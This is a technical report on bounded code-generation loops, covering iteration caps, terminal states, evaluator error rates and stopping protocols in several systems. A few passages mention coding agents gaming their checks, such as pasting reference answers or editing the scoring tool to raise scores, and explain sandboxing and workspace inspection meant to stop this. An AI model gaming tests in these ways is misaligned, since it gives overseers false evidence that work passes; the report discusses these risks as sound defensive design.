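# Generator, evaluator and reporter loops for code generation: how they stop and how they fail

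## What a bounded code-generation loop is

A bounded code-generation loop lets a language model try more than once, up to a limit, to write a working program. The model writes a program, and other software runs it against tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error messages and writes another version. The loop stops when a version passes or the software reaches the limit.

A bounded code-generation loop has four parts. The generator is the agent (a language model with instructions and tools) that writes or revises the program. The evaluator runs the program and returns a verdict with feedback; it may be plain code, a language model or both. The reporter states the outcome to a user or another system. The orchestrator is the software that calls the other parts in order and ends the loop. These parts are roles, and many systems give two roles to one component or split one role among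 several.

### One attempt from start to finish

In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) built a loop that translates insurance calculations from R into Python. Their harder example is a 265-line R program that estimates how much an insurer will still have to pay on past claims.

An analysis agent takes the R file and its data and summarises what the code computes. The translation agent, the generator, then writes a Python file. A compilation agent checks the syntax and runs the file. If the file crashes, the traceback (Python's printout of where and why it failed) goes back to the translation agent. If the file runs, a test runner agent runs 15 tests that existed before the run began, some of which compare the file's numbers with those of the original R program. The compilation agent and the test runner together are the evaluator.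 If every test passes, the loop ends and a report agent writes up the migration. If any test fails, the translation agent reads the error and its own current file, repairs the specific fault and submits again.

The translation agent never sees the reference numbers. Otherwise it could pass by pasting the right answers into the file.

Each program that reaches the evaluator is one attempt. The first draft is attempt 1, and later attempts are repairs or fresh starts. In ten runs of the harder example, Hatzesberger and Nonneman counted 1.2 retries on average, and one run needed four, so it passed on attempt 5. A simpler 198-line program passed on the first attempt in eight of ten runs. All twenty runs ended with a passing translation.

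Generated code needs to be run because even a capable model catches only some faults by reading it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several ways a plausible-looking patch can be wrong: it may not compile, it may pass the visible test and fail the wider suite, or it may depend on something left in the workspace. The last fault is also a reason to run each attempt in an isolated environment, or sandbox. If attempt 1 leaves a file behind, attempt 2 may pass only because the file is there. Isolation also limits the damage a bad program can do. AgentForge, a system that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes, gives each candidate program limited computing resources and no network access, and lets it proceed only after it has run successfully.

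### Why the loop needs a limit

In this report, the iteration cap is the maximum number of attempts the orchestrator allows, including the first draft. Hatzesberger and Nonneman allow five retries, so their cap is six. Other designers count "iterations" or "debugging turns", so two systems with the same stated limit can differ by one attempt.

The basic reason for a cap is that the model may never solve the task. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of success at every attempt. Without a cap, the loop takes ten attempts on average. If the chance is zero, the loop never ends. For a long time, the orchestrator receives the same results in both cases, one failure after another, and every attempt uses model calls and test time. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) calls the result an "unattended runaway", in which a loop with no stopping rule tied to the task, no check for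 lack of progress and no budget keeps working on the same problem until the money runs out, or takes several consequential actions before anyone notices.

An evaluator that is too strict has the same effect. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a page of sample code from the company that makes the Claude models, contains a loop that exits only when the evaluator returns "PASS". The evaluator is a model that reads the code without running it, and its instructions are to pass the code only if it has no further suggestions. In the worked example, the generator writes a stack (a list that adds and removes items at one end) that can also report its smallest item. The evaluator finds the code generally correct and as fast as the task requires, but sends it back, partly because of how it handles an empty stack and partly because it lacks documentation and type hints. There is nearly always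 something more to suggest about a piece of code, and the sample sets no limit on iterations. However, it is teaching code, and Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes Anthropic's guidance that stopping conditions such as a maximum number of iterations are common "to maintain control".

Once a loop has a limit, it can end without a working program, and the software needs to record which kind of ending occurred. That recorded reason is the terminal state. Four of the names that Macedo uses cover the loops at issue here:

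- **Success:** the evaluator passed a program.
- **Blocked:** something outside the program prevents further work, such as a missing compiler or a refused permission.
- **Stalled:** a stagnation check ended the loop after a set number of attempts without progress.
- **Exhausted:** the attempts, the time or the money ran out before any program passed.

Macedo also includes a clean "no-op" for loops that start on a schedule and find nothing to do. A loop that starts with a program to write will rarely need it.

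Macedo also insists that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. If an orchestrator returns the latest program unlabelled when the attempts run out, the user can't tell that it failed. Macedo read fifty loops in a public catalogue, the Loop Library, and found that 74% name their terminal states, while about a quarter don't. The catalogue is not a random sample, and the classification is one person's reading.

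### Three things called a loop

Programmers use "loop" to mean a `for` or `while` statement that repeats some instructions. Almost every program has these, including those the generator writes.

People who build coding agents often use "loop" to mean the cycle of tool calls inside a single agent. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) prints the whole cycle in 18 lines of code from Ark, a small coding agent for research and teaching. On each pass, the code prompts the model to choose a tool. The model can list files, read one, search for text or run the project's tests. The code runs the tool, stores the output and prompts the model again. When the model requests `finish`, it submits its changes and the function returns them. If the model doesn't request `finish` within a maximum number of passes, the function stops and returns an error.

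The outer loop decides whether to call the agents again. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) explains a bare version called the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. A short script takes the next task from a list, starts a new agent on it, runs the checks and saves the code if they pass. The script repeats this with a new agent each time, which has no memory of the previous one beyond what is in the files, until the list is finished or the script reaches its iteration limit.

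The cycles are nested, which causes confusion about limits. One attempt in the outer loop may contain dozens of tool calls in the inner one. Ark's model can run the project's tests several times before it finishes, but those runs don't count as attempts here because the model has not yet submitted anything to an outside evaluator. Ark's maximum therefore limits tool requests, whereas an iteration cap limits the number of submitted programs.

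The inner and outer loops also end on different evidence. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe stop when the model ends its turn. Their inner loop therefore ends when the model stops asking for tools, whether or not the program works. The outer loop checks the program, and the caps, terminal states and final reports discussed here all belong to it.

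### Where the design came from

The research versions date from 2023 and differ mainly in which component evaluates the output. In Self-Refine, as Macedo summarises it, a model generated a draft, critiqued it and revised it in place. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used three models. An Actor produced the work, an Evaluator scored it, and a Self-Reflection model turned the score into written advice, which the Actor read before its next trial. For programming tasks, the system wrote its own unit tests, which are small checks on individual pieces of code. The trials continued until the Evaluator judged the result correct.

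In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe a loop that ends when the feedback indicates that the program is correct or when the model reaches its maximum number of debugging turns. These two stopping conditions give the basic form of a bounded loop. When a task came with unit tests, the results could show whether the program was correct. When it had none, as with database queries, the model explained its code in plain language, compared the explanation with the question and judged whether the code was correct. On a set of Python problems with three tests each, Chen and colleagues showed the model one test and kept the other two for the final grading. Tests like these two, which the generator never sees and gets no feedback from, are called held-out tests.

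AgentCoder came at the end of the same year. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AgentCoder*, divided the work among three agents:

- The programmer agent works through the problem in steps (understand it, choose a method, write pseudocode, write the code) and later repairs the code from error messages.
- The test designer agent writes tests for ordinary inputs, for edge cases such as an empty list, and for very large inputs. It works from the task description and does not see the finished code.
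- The test executor agent is a plain Python script with no language model in it. It runs the code against the tests on the local machine. If everything passes, it returns the code to the developer, and otherwise it sends the errors to the programmer agent.

The loop ends on a pass or when the iteration budget is spent.

The test designer does not see the code. A model that writes a function and its tests in one conversation can overlook the same case in both. If the function mishandles an empty list, the tests may well omit that case, and the faulty function passes. Huang and colleagues measured higher scores with separate agents than with a single one.

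In December 2024 Anthropic published its sample code under the name "evaluator-optimizer", which is still used. Anthropic recommends the pattern for tasks with clear criteria, where feedback demonstrably improves the answer. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists it as one of the three patterns Anthropic sees most often in production.

In June 2026, the idea gained a slogan from the developer Peter Steinberger, quoted in Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026): "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said much the same about writing loops instead of prompts. The basic cycle of write, check and retry was already three years old, but according to Osmani, the surrounding machinery now came inside the products. A year earlier, anyone who wanted such a loop had to write and maintain a lot of shell scripts. Now both Codex and Claude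 Code offered scheduled runs, separate working copies for parallel agents, and sub-agents that check each other's work. Osmani was intrigued but sceptical, and warned readers to watch their token costs (the charges for text that models read and write).

### Which component plays which role

He, Treude and Lo (2024), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, reviewed 71 studies and listed the roles that recur in code generation: orchestrator, programmer, reviewer, tester and information retriever. The list doesn't include a reporter, which fits AgentCoder, where the script that runs the tests also passes on the result. A separate reporter seems to be less common, though someone or something always has to tell the user how the loop ended.

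In *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulation, a task executor runs the computations and writes a report on the results. A second coding agent, the solution evaluator, reads the task and the report and inspects the workspace, partly to catch cheating. It fills in five yes-or-no fields, such as whether any bugs need fixing and whether all the required results are present. If work remains, it adds a plan for the next round. After five iterations without a satisfactory report, the system marks the task as failed.

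| Role | AgentCoder (Huang and colleagues) | R-to-Python migration (Hatzesberger and Nonneman) | *El Agente Forjador* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Programmer agent | Translation agent | Task executor |
| Evaluator | Test designer agent and test executor script | Compilation agent and test runner agent | Solution evaluator |
| Reporter | Test executor script, which returns passing code | Report agent | Task executor, which writes the report under evaluation |
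| Orchestrator | Test executor script, which routes code and errors | Workflow code with a fixed order of steps | Software that restarts the task executor |
| Limit | Iteration budget | Five retries (six attempts) | Five iterations |

The reporter's place in the sequence differs between systems. In *El Agente Forjador*, the report comes before the verdict and is part of what the evaluator judges. In the migration system, the report agent runs last and also receives cases that are still unsolved when the retries run out. It takes its run statistics ready-made from the execution log, so the language model does not have to work out how many attempts the translation took.

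## How the evaluator turns a test run into a verdict

The loop can repair a wrong program only if the evaluator detects that it is wrong.

### From text to verdict

The evaluator first extracts the program from the model's reply, which often mixes code with explanation, and saves it as a file. If the generator edits files in a workspace, the evaluator uses those files instead. Mistakes at this step look like programming errors. If a sentence of explanation ends up in the file, Python raises a syntax error even though the code was fine.

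Next, the evaluator starts a sandbox and copies in the program and the tests. *The AI Telco Engineer* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write algorithms for wireless networks. Each agent gets a fresh sandbox at every iteration. The agents can run the evaluation tool but can't edit it, because they might otherwise raise their scores by changing the scoring.

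The evaluator then runs the program under a time limit, so that a program stuck in an endless loop can't hold up the whole system. The right limit depends on the job. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows three hours per run for programs that train machine-learning models. A time limit also restricts how much computation a program can use, which Aït Aoudia and colleagues treat as a useful side effect. If the limit is too short, the evaluator fails correct but slow programs.

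When the program ends, the evaluator reads its exit code, a number that every program passes to the operating system. Zero conventionally means no error. If the program is a test runner, zero normally means that all the tests passed. If it is the generated program itself, zero means only that it finished without crashing, and it may still have calculated the wrong insurance reserve. A careful evaluator also checks how many tests ran, because a run with no tests has no failures but should not count as a pass. Pytest, a widely used Python test runner, returns a separate exit code when no tests ran.

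The last step turns these results into a verdict and feedback. The evaluation tool in *The AI Telco Engineer* returns a success flag, a score and optional diagnostics. If the program crashes, the agent gets the traceback. The tool can also fail a program that runs without error but breaks a constraint, such as a limit on a second measure, so that the score ranks only programs that meet the constraint. MLZero has an agent that condenses the error log into a short summary with a suggested fix. The generator then doesn't have to read long logs, but a wrong diagnosis can lead it to try to fix the wrong fault. If the sandbox itself breaks, the run provides no evidence about the program, so the evaluator should report an infrastructure fault rather than a failed attempt.

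### The verification ladder

How much a verdict is worth depends on the kind of check behind it. Macedo arranges the possible checks on a five-level ladder, with the most rigorous first:

1. A deterministic check, such as an exit code, an assertion (a statement in the code that has to be true) or a comparison with a stored correct output.
2. A rule about the text, such as a required file format or a linter, which flags suspicious code without running it.
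3. Delayed evidence from the field, such as tests, a deployment or a customer's response.
4. A language model that scores the result against a rubric.
5. A human who approves it.

Checks at levels 1 and 2 can run immediately and unattended. Level 3 checks are still objective, but slow. Macedo's main warning is "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1", and where a loop can't avoid a model judge, Macedo wants the judge to be a different model from the one that did the work. Of the fifty loops in the Loop Library, half rely mainly on level 1, a fifth on level 2, 22% on a model judge, and one on a human.

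Macedo puts assertions and exit codes at level 1 of this ladder and "tests" at level 3, but a unit test suite is a batch of assertions with an exit code. The quick tests in a code-generation loop therefore fit better at level 1, and level 3 suits a slow suite or a trial on a live system.

The ladder also doesn't cover whether a check tests for the right thing. If the stored expected output contains a typo, a level 1 check will reject every correct program, every time. A human reviewer at level 5 might notice the typo at once.

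### Three evaluators compared

The evaluation tool in *The AI Telco Engineer* and the test executor script in AgentCoder only run tests, and plain code produces the verdict. This takes little compute, and the same program gets the same verdict every time, barring chance effects in the program or its environment. The verdict covers only what somebody wrote into the tests.

MLZero adds a language model to the exit-code check because its tasks rarely come with a suitable test. The system receives raw data and has to produce predictions, and the correct answers stay hidden until the final grading. A script can train a useless model, write its predictions to a file and exit with zero. The evaluator first checks the exit code, then gives the language model the task, the code and the logs. The language model returns FINISH or FIX with a brief analysis. Its prompt includes a warning that code can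 run without errors and still have faulty logic or miss a requirement, so it can return FIX even when the exit code is zero.

A second check like this should reduce false accepts and increase false rejects, since a program has to pass both. Fang and colleagues tell the model to answer FIX for "performance problems" as well as errors, but the prompt doesn't define how poor the performance has to be. A strict model could keep rejecting a usable program, much as Anthropic's sample evaluator did, although MLZero stops after five iterations.

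The evaluator in *El Agente Forjador* has no test suite to run. Its five yes-or-no fields record:

- whether there are bugs to fix;
- whether the scripts cover all the required computations;
- whether the task needs further simulation;
- whether the report contains all the required results;
- whether another step is needed, which is true if any of the other four fields shows a problem.

The fifth field gives the verdict, and the others give the reasons for it. These reasons make the result more useful than a bare FIX because they distinguish a buggy script from a missing chart, which helps guide the next attempt. But most of the fields concern completeness. In the hardest chemistry task, on strain in ring-shaped molecules, one mistake in the method, such as leaving out a standard energy correction, makes every later number wrong. A report with that mistake can still contain every required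 table. The evaluator will catch the mistake only if its underlying model has enough chemistry knowledge to recognize it.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared such judges with human experts. Three code-writing systems attempted 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements, and three experts agreed on which requirements each system had met. A plain model judge matched the experts' consensus about 70% of the time, and a judge built as an agent matched it about 90% of the time. Before the experts conferred, pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the judgments.

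The 70% agreement is worse than it sounds, because the experts found that the systems met only 22% to 45% of the requirements, even when the experts ignored whether earlier steps had worked. A judge that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them on 55% to 78% of the requirements. The models date from 2024 and newer ones should do better, but an agreement rate alone is a poor measure of how often a judge passes bad work.

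### Tests that a model writes for itself

Tests come from three main sources. People may have already written them for the project. An older program may supply the right answers, as in the R-to-Python migration. Or a model may write them from the task description, which is the only option when the user provides nothing but a request.

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues measured how often a model's own tests give the wrong verdict on its code. Their system, Reflexion, had GPT-4 write tests for each problem, discarded any that failed a syntax check and kept at most six. The loop raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. They attribute the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed the model's tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, against 1.4% on HumanEval. The loop stops when a program passes, so these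 wrong programs were never repaired.

The 16.3% is the share of passing programs that were wrong. The chance that a wrong program passes, or the false-accept rate, is a different number and probably much larger. Shinn and colleagues also found that 59% of the MBPP programs that failed their tests were correct. If these shares describe first drafts, of which 80% were correct, then about 84% of the drafts passed, including about two thirds of the wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, only about one in twenty wrong drafts passed on HumanEval. The rates differ this much even though one model wrote both sets of tests by the same method, so a false-accept rate from one kind of task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

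Shinn and colleagues prefer tests that wrongly reject correct code to tests that wrongly accept faulty code, because the generator may identify a bad test and leave its code unchanged. Even unreliable tests can be better than none. On 50 hard Rust problems, a single draft solved 60%, Reflexion with its tests solved 68%, and Reflexion without tests solved 52%. Without tests, the loop had no signal that a program was already correct, so the model went on making harmful edits.

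Newer models still write many bad tests. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found only about 40–50% of generated tests usable. Some tests came with extra classes that overrode existing code, so they may have checked the model's replacement instead of the real program. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites another study in which the share of invalid model-written unit tests was often 34–62%.

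A test that doesn't compile is easy to discard, but a test that runs and reflects a misunderstanding of the task is harder to catch. *Consistency Meets Verification* tries to filter out such tests by running the generated tests against several candidate programs and looking for agreement. This should remove random mistakes, but it can't do much if the model misread the task the same way in the tests and in the programs.

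When a model tests a verifier it wrote, its self-tests can miss conditions that the task doesn't justify. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 model-written verifiers that imposed such a condition. For eight of them, the self-tests used only solutions that already met it. In a similar case, a verifier treated a missing optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. Every self-test with a valid solution supplied the argument, so none exposed the mistake. Adding wrong solutions to the self-tests doesn't help either, because rejecting them is the correct result even if the verifier does so because of the unjustified condition.

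A count of bugs caught is a poor score for a test generator, because a suite that fails all code catches every bug. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports false alarms on correct code as well as bugs caught, and concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

### Human-written tests that reject correct programs

Tests written by people produce the same errors, and the best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem description and the code. Its fix passes if it satisfies the tests from the original human fix and breaks none of the older tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark was released in 2024, partly to remove unfair tests.

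OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description never mentioned.

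One task is to improve support for type hints in a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A working fix that gives the function another name fails with an import error before any test runs. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

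The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. Still, it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 have serious flaws.

The models never saw these tests. A loop that passes error messages back would partly fix the import error problem, because the traceback names the missing function and the model can add it on attempt 2. The false reject still uses up one attempt. With a vaguer message, such as a bare "test failed", the model wouldn't know which function to add.

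OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. An automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard of proof when they audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. Two AI models examined every assertion in the tests that a fix must pass. When either suspected that an assertion might reject a correct fix, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. The suspicion counted only if the tests rejected that fix. On this basis, 55% of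 the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. The verdict still depends on a model's opinion that the alternative fix was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts, and agreed that 33 demanded something the task didn't specify.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false accepts. Of 1,854 distinct fixes that passed, all from a small model, at least 26.1% were wrong because they changed behaviour that the original code and the human fix shared. This method misses fixes that are merely incomplete. Like Reflexion's 16.3%, the 26.1% is a share of passing programs.

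Ordinary tests also leave some faults unchecked. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared current models and found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark. If the user would call an insecure program wrong, the false-accept rate of an ordinary test suite is much higher than its designer probably thinks.

### What these errors do to a loop

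To see how evaluator errors build up over repeated attempts, let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, α the chance that the evaluator accepts a wrong program (the false-accept rate), and β the chance that it rejects a correct one (the false-reject rate).

The evaluator can accept an attempt in two ways. The program is correct and gets through, with probability p(1 − β), or it is wrong and gets through anyway, with probability (1 − p)α. The total chance of acceptance is

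a = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

and the share of accepted programs that are correct is p(1 − β)/a.

The loop reaches attempt k only if the evaluator has rejected the k − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − a)^(k−1). It then returns a wrong program at attempt k with probability (1 − p)α. Adding this up over all attempts from 1 to the cap N gives the chance that the loop returns a wrong program:

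[(1 − p)α / a] · [1 − (1 − a)^N]

The chance of returning a correct program is the same expression with p(1 − β) in place of (1 − p)α.

Suppose an evaluator accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 5% of correct ones. On a fairly easy task, where 30% of attempts are correct, about 80% of the programs it accepts are correct. On a hard task, where 5% of attempts are correct, only a third of the programs it accepts are correct.

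| Chance that an attempt is correct | Iteration cap | Loop returns a correct program | Loop returns a wrong program | No program passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 30% | 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 1 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
| 5% | 5 | 17.9% | 35.8% | 46.4% |

On the hard task, raising the cap increases correct returns from 4.8% to 17.9% and wrong returns from 9.5% to 35.8%. The user sees a pass whether the returned program is right or wrong. The cap doesn't affect the ratio of correct to wrong returns. With these error rates, an accepted program is more likely to be right than wrong only if p is above about 9.5%.

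On hard tasks, the share of accepted programs that are correct depends far more on the false-accept rate, α, than on the false-reject rate. Cutting α from 10% to 1% raises that share from 33% to 83% on the hard task. Removing false rejects while α stays at 10% raises it only to 34%.

A late pass is also less reliable than an early one. Suppose half of a system's tasks are the easy kind and half the hard kind. Then 67% of the programs accepted on attempt 1 are correct, but only 54% of those accepted on attempt 5 are, because the loop has already finished most of the easy tasks by then.

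Kadam observed a similar effect in practice. With two of Google's Gemma models, code chosen from several samples by an automated ranking became less correct, as measured by hidden tests, as the number of samples increased. The formula doesn't apply directly, because this method compares all the samples instead of stopping at the first pass. But the cause is probably related, since each extra sample adds another chance that an imperfect check will select incorrect code.

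All of this assumes that the three rates stay the same from one attempt to the next and that attempts are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't make the same mistake more likely on the next. Real loops break the independence assumption because they usually run the same tests every time.

If no test covers the empty list, a program that mishandles only the empty list passes whether it appears on attempt 1 or attempt 5. Feedback may raise α as the loop goes on, because the generator repairs the faults that the tests detect, and a growing share of the remaining wrong programs have only faults that the tests miss.

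False rejects repeat too. A β of 5% could mean that every correct program has a 5% chance of being rejected, in which case another attempt will often get a correct program accepted. It could also mean that 5% of tasks have a test that rejects every correct program. On those tasks β is 100%, and no number of attempts will get a correct program accepted. With p at 30% and α at 10%, five attempts at such a task end with a wrong program accepted 30% of the time and nothing accepted the other 70%.

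The SWE-Gym audit suggests that many false rejects are of this repeating kind. Zhang and colleagues grouped a sample of SWE-Gym tasks by how often a small model solved them in eight tries. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one task, the test required a second feature that the description didn't mention. Out of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what was described and failed, and the only attempt that passed had gone beyond the description. Improving the description can help with such a task much more than making more attempts. In a different task from the same project, adding one sentence with the missing requirement raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight tries.

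## How the orchestrator decides to stop

A passing verdict ends the loop. After any other verdict, the orchestrator must either start another attempt or give up and record why. The stopping protocol is the set of conditions that end the loop and the order in which the orchestrator checks them.

### The protocol as a formula

Suppose the evaluator has just returned its verdict on attempt k. The orchestrator stops if

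pass or blocked or s ≥ S or k ≥ N or c ≥ C

s is the number of attempts since the best score last improved, and S is the stagnation limit. N is the iteration cap, c is the money or time spent so far, and C is the budget. The score can be the number of tests that pass.

The same protocol in pseudocode:

```
attempts = 0
stale = 0
best = -1
feedback = none

repeat:
    program = generate(task, feedback)
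    attempts = attempts + 1
    result = evaluate(program)

    if result.passed:               return SUCCESS
    if result.blocked:              return BLOCKED

    if result.score > best:
        best = result.score
        stale = 0
    else:
        stale = stale + 1

    if stale >= stagnation_limit:   return STALLED
    if attempts >= cap:             return EXHAUSTED
    if spent() >= budget:           return EXHAUSTED

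    feedback = result.feedback
```

The cap guarantees that the loop ends, provided every attempt ends. The budget is there because attempts differ in size, and one long repair can use more of it than five short ones. The stagnation check stops the loop when further attempts would probably fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists much the same conditions and ranks the stagnation check as the most important safety mechanism after the cap.

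The orchestrator runs these checks only between attempts. If the generator gets stuck in a cycle of tool calls, the orchestrator never reaches the next check, so the generator needs its own limit. A less serious problem is that an attempt can exceed the budget before the next check. Suppose the budget is $10 and the loop has spent $9 after attempt 3. The orchestrator starts attempt 4, which costs $4, and the loop stops at $13. If the orchestrator must not overspend, it has to pass the remaining budget to the generator as a limit.

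*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a developer limits the inner agent's turns and wrongly assumes that this also limits the outer loop. The outer loop can call the agent again, which restarts the inner count. If both loops have limits, the limits multiply, so an agent allowed five attempts and 40 tool calls per attempt can make 200 calls. Macedo therefore wants a combined limit on any loop that contains another.

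### Why the order of the checks matters

The order in which the orchestrator checks the conditions affects only which reason it records for stopping, because any one of them is enough to stop the loop.

In this example, a task has eight tests, a cap of four attempts and a stagnation limit of two attempts without a new best score. The four attempts pass 0, 6, 6 and 5 tests.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Best so far | Attempts since a new best | Conditions that hold |
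|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | Stagnation limit and cap |

After attempt 4, both the stagnation check and the cap would end the loop. The pseudocode checks for stagnation first, so it records the run as stalled. If it checked the cap first, it would record the same run as exhausted.

The label matters because people act on it. "Stalled" is more useful here because someone who reads it is more likely to look at the two tests that keep failing. Someone who reads "exhausted" might raise the cap, but even with a cap of eight, the stagnation check would have stopped this run after attempt 4. An orchestrator can also avoid choosing between the labels by recording every condition that holds.

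If a tie counted as a new best score, attempt 3 would reset the count, and only the cap would apply after attempt 4.

Checking for a pass first matters more than the order of the other two checks. If attempt 4 had passed all eight tests, the run would also have reached its cap, and an orchestrator that checked the cap first would have recorded a working program as a failure and perhaps thrown it away. The check for a blocked run should also come before the stagnation check, because a broken test machine produces no new best scores and can make a loop look stalled.

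*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports an ordering bug in a loop where one model answers questions and another criticises the answers. The project had two copies of the stopping logic, one that ran during the loop and one that worked out afterwards why the loop had stopped. They checked the conditions in different orders, so the recorded reason could differ from the real one. Shrivastava replaced both with a single function that checks the cap last and has no setting to turn it off.

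Even that function has a small gap, at least in the simplified version that Shrivastava prints. In round 1 it has no earlier answer to compare with, so it returns "continue" before checking the cap. With a cap of one round, the surrounding `for` loop would still end the run, but without recording a reason.

### Who makes the decision

All the checks in the pseudocode are plain code. Real systems often leave at least one of them to a language model.

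LoopAgent, a component of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), runs a list of sub-agents in order and then starts the list again. According to Google's *Loop template workflow agent*, the loop ends when it reaches the `max_iterations` set by the developer or when a sub-agent escalates, which means it sets a flag to end the loop. LoopAgent has no stopping logic of its own. Google has replaced such templates with more flexible workflows in ADK 2.0 for Python and Go, but the example on that page still shows how a model can end a loop.

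The example improves a short story. A critic model reads the draft and, if it meets the criteria, has to reply with exactly "No major issues found." A second model, the refiner, reads the reply. If the reply is that exact phrase, the refiner has to call a tool named `exit_loop`, which sets the flag. Otherwise it rewrites the story. The loop therefore ends early only if both models follow their instructions exactly. If the critic adds a compliment after the phrase, the refiner may well keep rewriting, and if the exit tool is missing, only the cap can end the loop.

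The cap in this example also lets an unchecked draft through. The first draft is written before the loop begins, and each pass critiques the current draft and then rewrites it. With a limit of five passes, the critic reads drafts 1 to 5, and the refiner then writes draft 6, which is returned without review. A code-generation loop with the same structure could return a program that the evaluator had never run. Running the generator first and the evaluator second in each pass avoids this.

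AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, lets the developer choose the stopping conditions. Microsoft's *Termination* lists eleven built-in conditions, including limits on messages, tokens and time, a text match, and the execution of a named function. AutoGen checks the chosen condition after each agent's response and records a reason, such as "Text 'APPROVE' mentioned", when the run stops.

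Developers can join stop conditions with OR, so that either one ends the run, or with AND, so that both have to hold. A message limit only works as a limit when it is joined with OR. If a developer uses AND to join a ten-message limit to a text match for the critic's approval, a run in which the critic never approves continues indefinitely.

A message limit also counts every message, including the user's request, rather than only the writer's attempts. In one of Microsoft's examples, a writer and a critic work on a haiku with a limit of three messages. The user's request is the first message, the haiku the second and the critique the third, so the run ends before the writer can respond. When the user resumes it, the count starts again. The writer revises the haiku, the critic approves it, and the writer thanks the critic in the third message. Software that took the last message as the result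 would return the thank-you note instead of the haiku. With a limit of ten on a new task, the writer could produce five drafts, but the critic would see only four of them.

The text match is easy to trigger by mistake. In the same example, the critic has to reply "APPROVE" once the writer has dealt with its feedback, but the condition fires on any mention of the word. A critic that wrote "I can't APPROVE this yet" would end the run, and so would a writer that quoted the word from the conversation. Microsoft's reference page for these conditions, *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, describes a `sources` setting that limits the match to messages from chosen agents. If only the critic is chosen, the writer can no longer end the run by quoting the word, but the critic could still end it by using the word in a refusal.

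Requiring the critic to call a function named `approve` is more reliable, because merely writing the word doesn't end the run. However, Microsoft's sample code for this condition checks only the function's name, so a call that failed with an error would also end the run. An approval is still a model's opinion, so a developer who has tests can instead write a condition that reads the test result, since AutoGen accepts any function of the messages as a condition.

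In *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the agent usually ends its own run when the model requests no further actions, before reaching the maximum number of iterations the software allows. Plug-ins can force another iteration, for instance after a shell command returns output that the model has to read. Like Ark's limit, this maximum limits iterations of the inner loop, not the number of attempts.

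Such an ending doesn't show that the program works. With GPT-5.2 as the model, Confucius solved 59% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On the other 41%, the run ended without a fix that passed the tests, although some of those failures are probably due to broken tasks in the benchmark. A user who needs to know whether a fix passes has to run the tests separately.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoFyn, a system that works in rounds. A separate process outside the model starts a new model session for each round, saves the work and decides whether to begin another. Normally the lead agent may stop once the result has met the goal's acceptance test. In a "time-locked" run, the process does not end the session until the budget runs out or the user intervenes.

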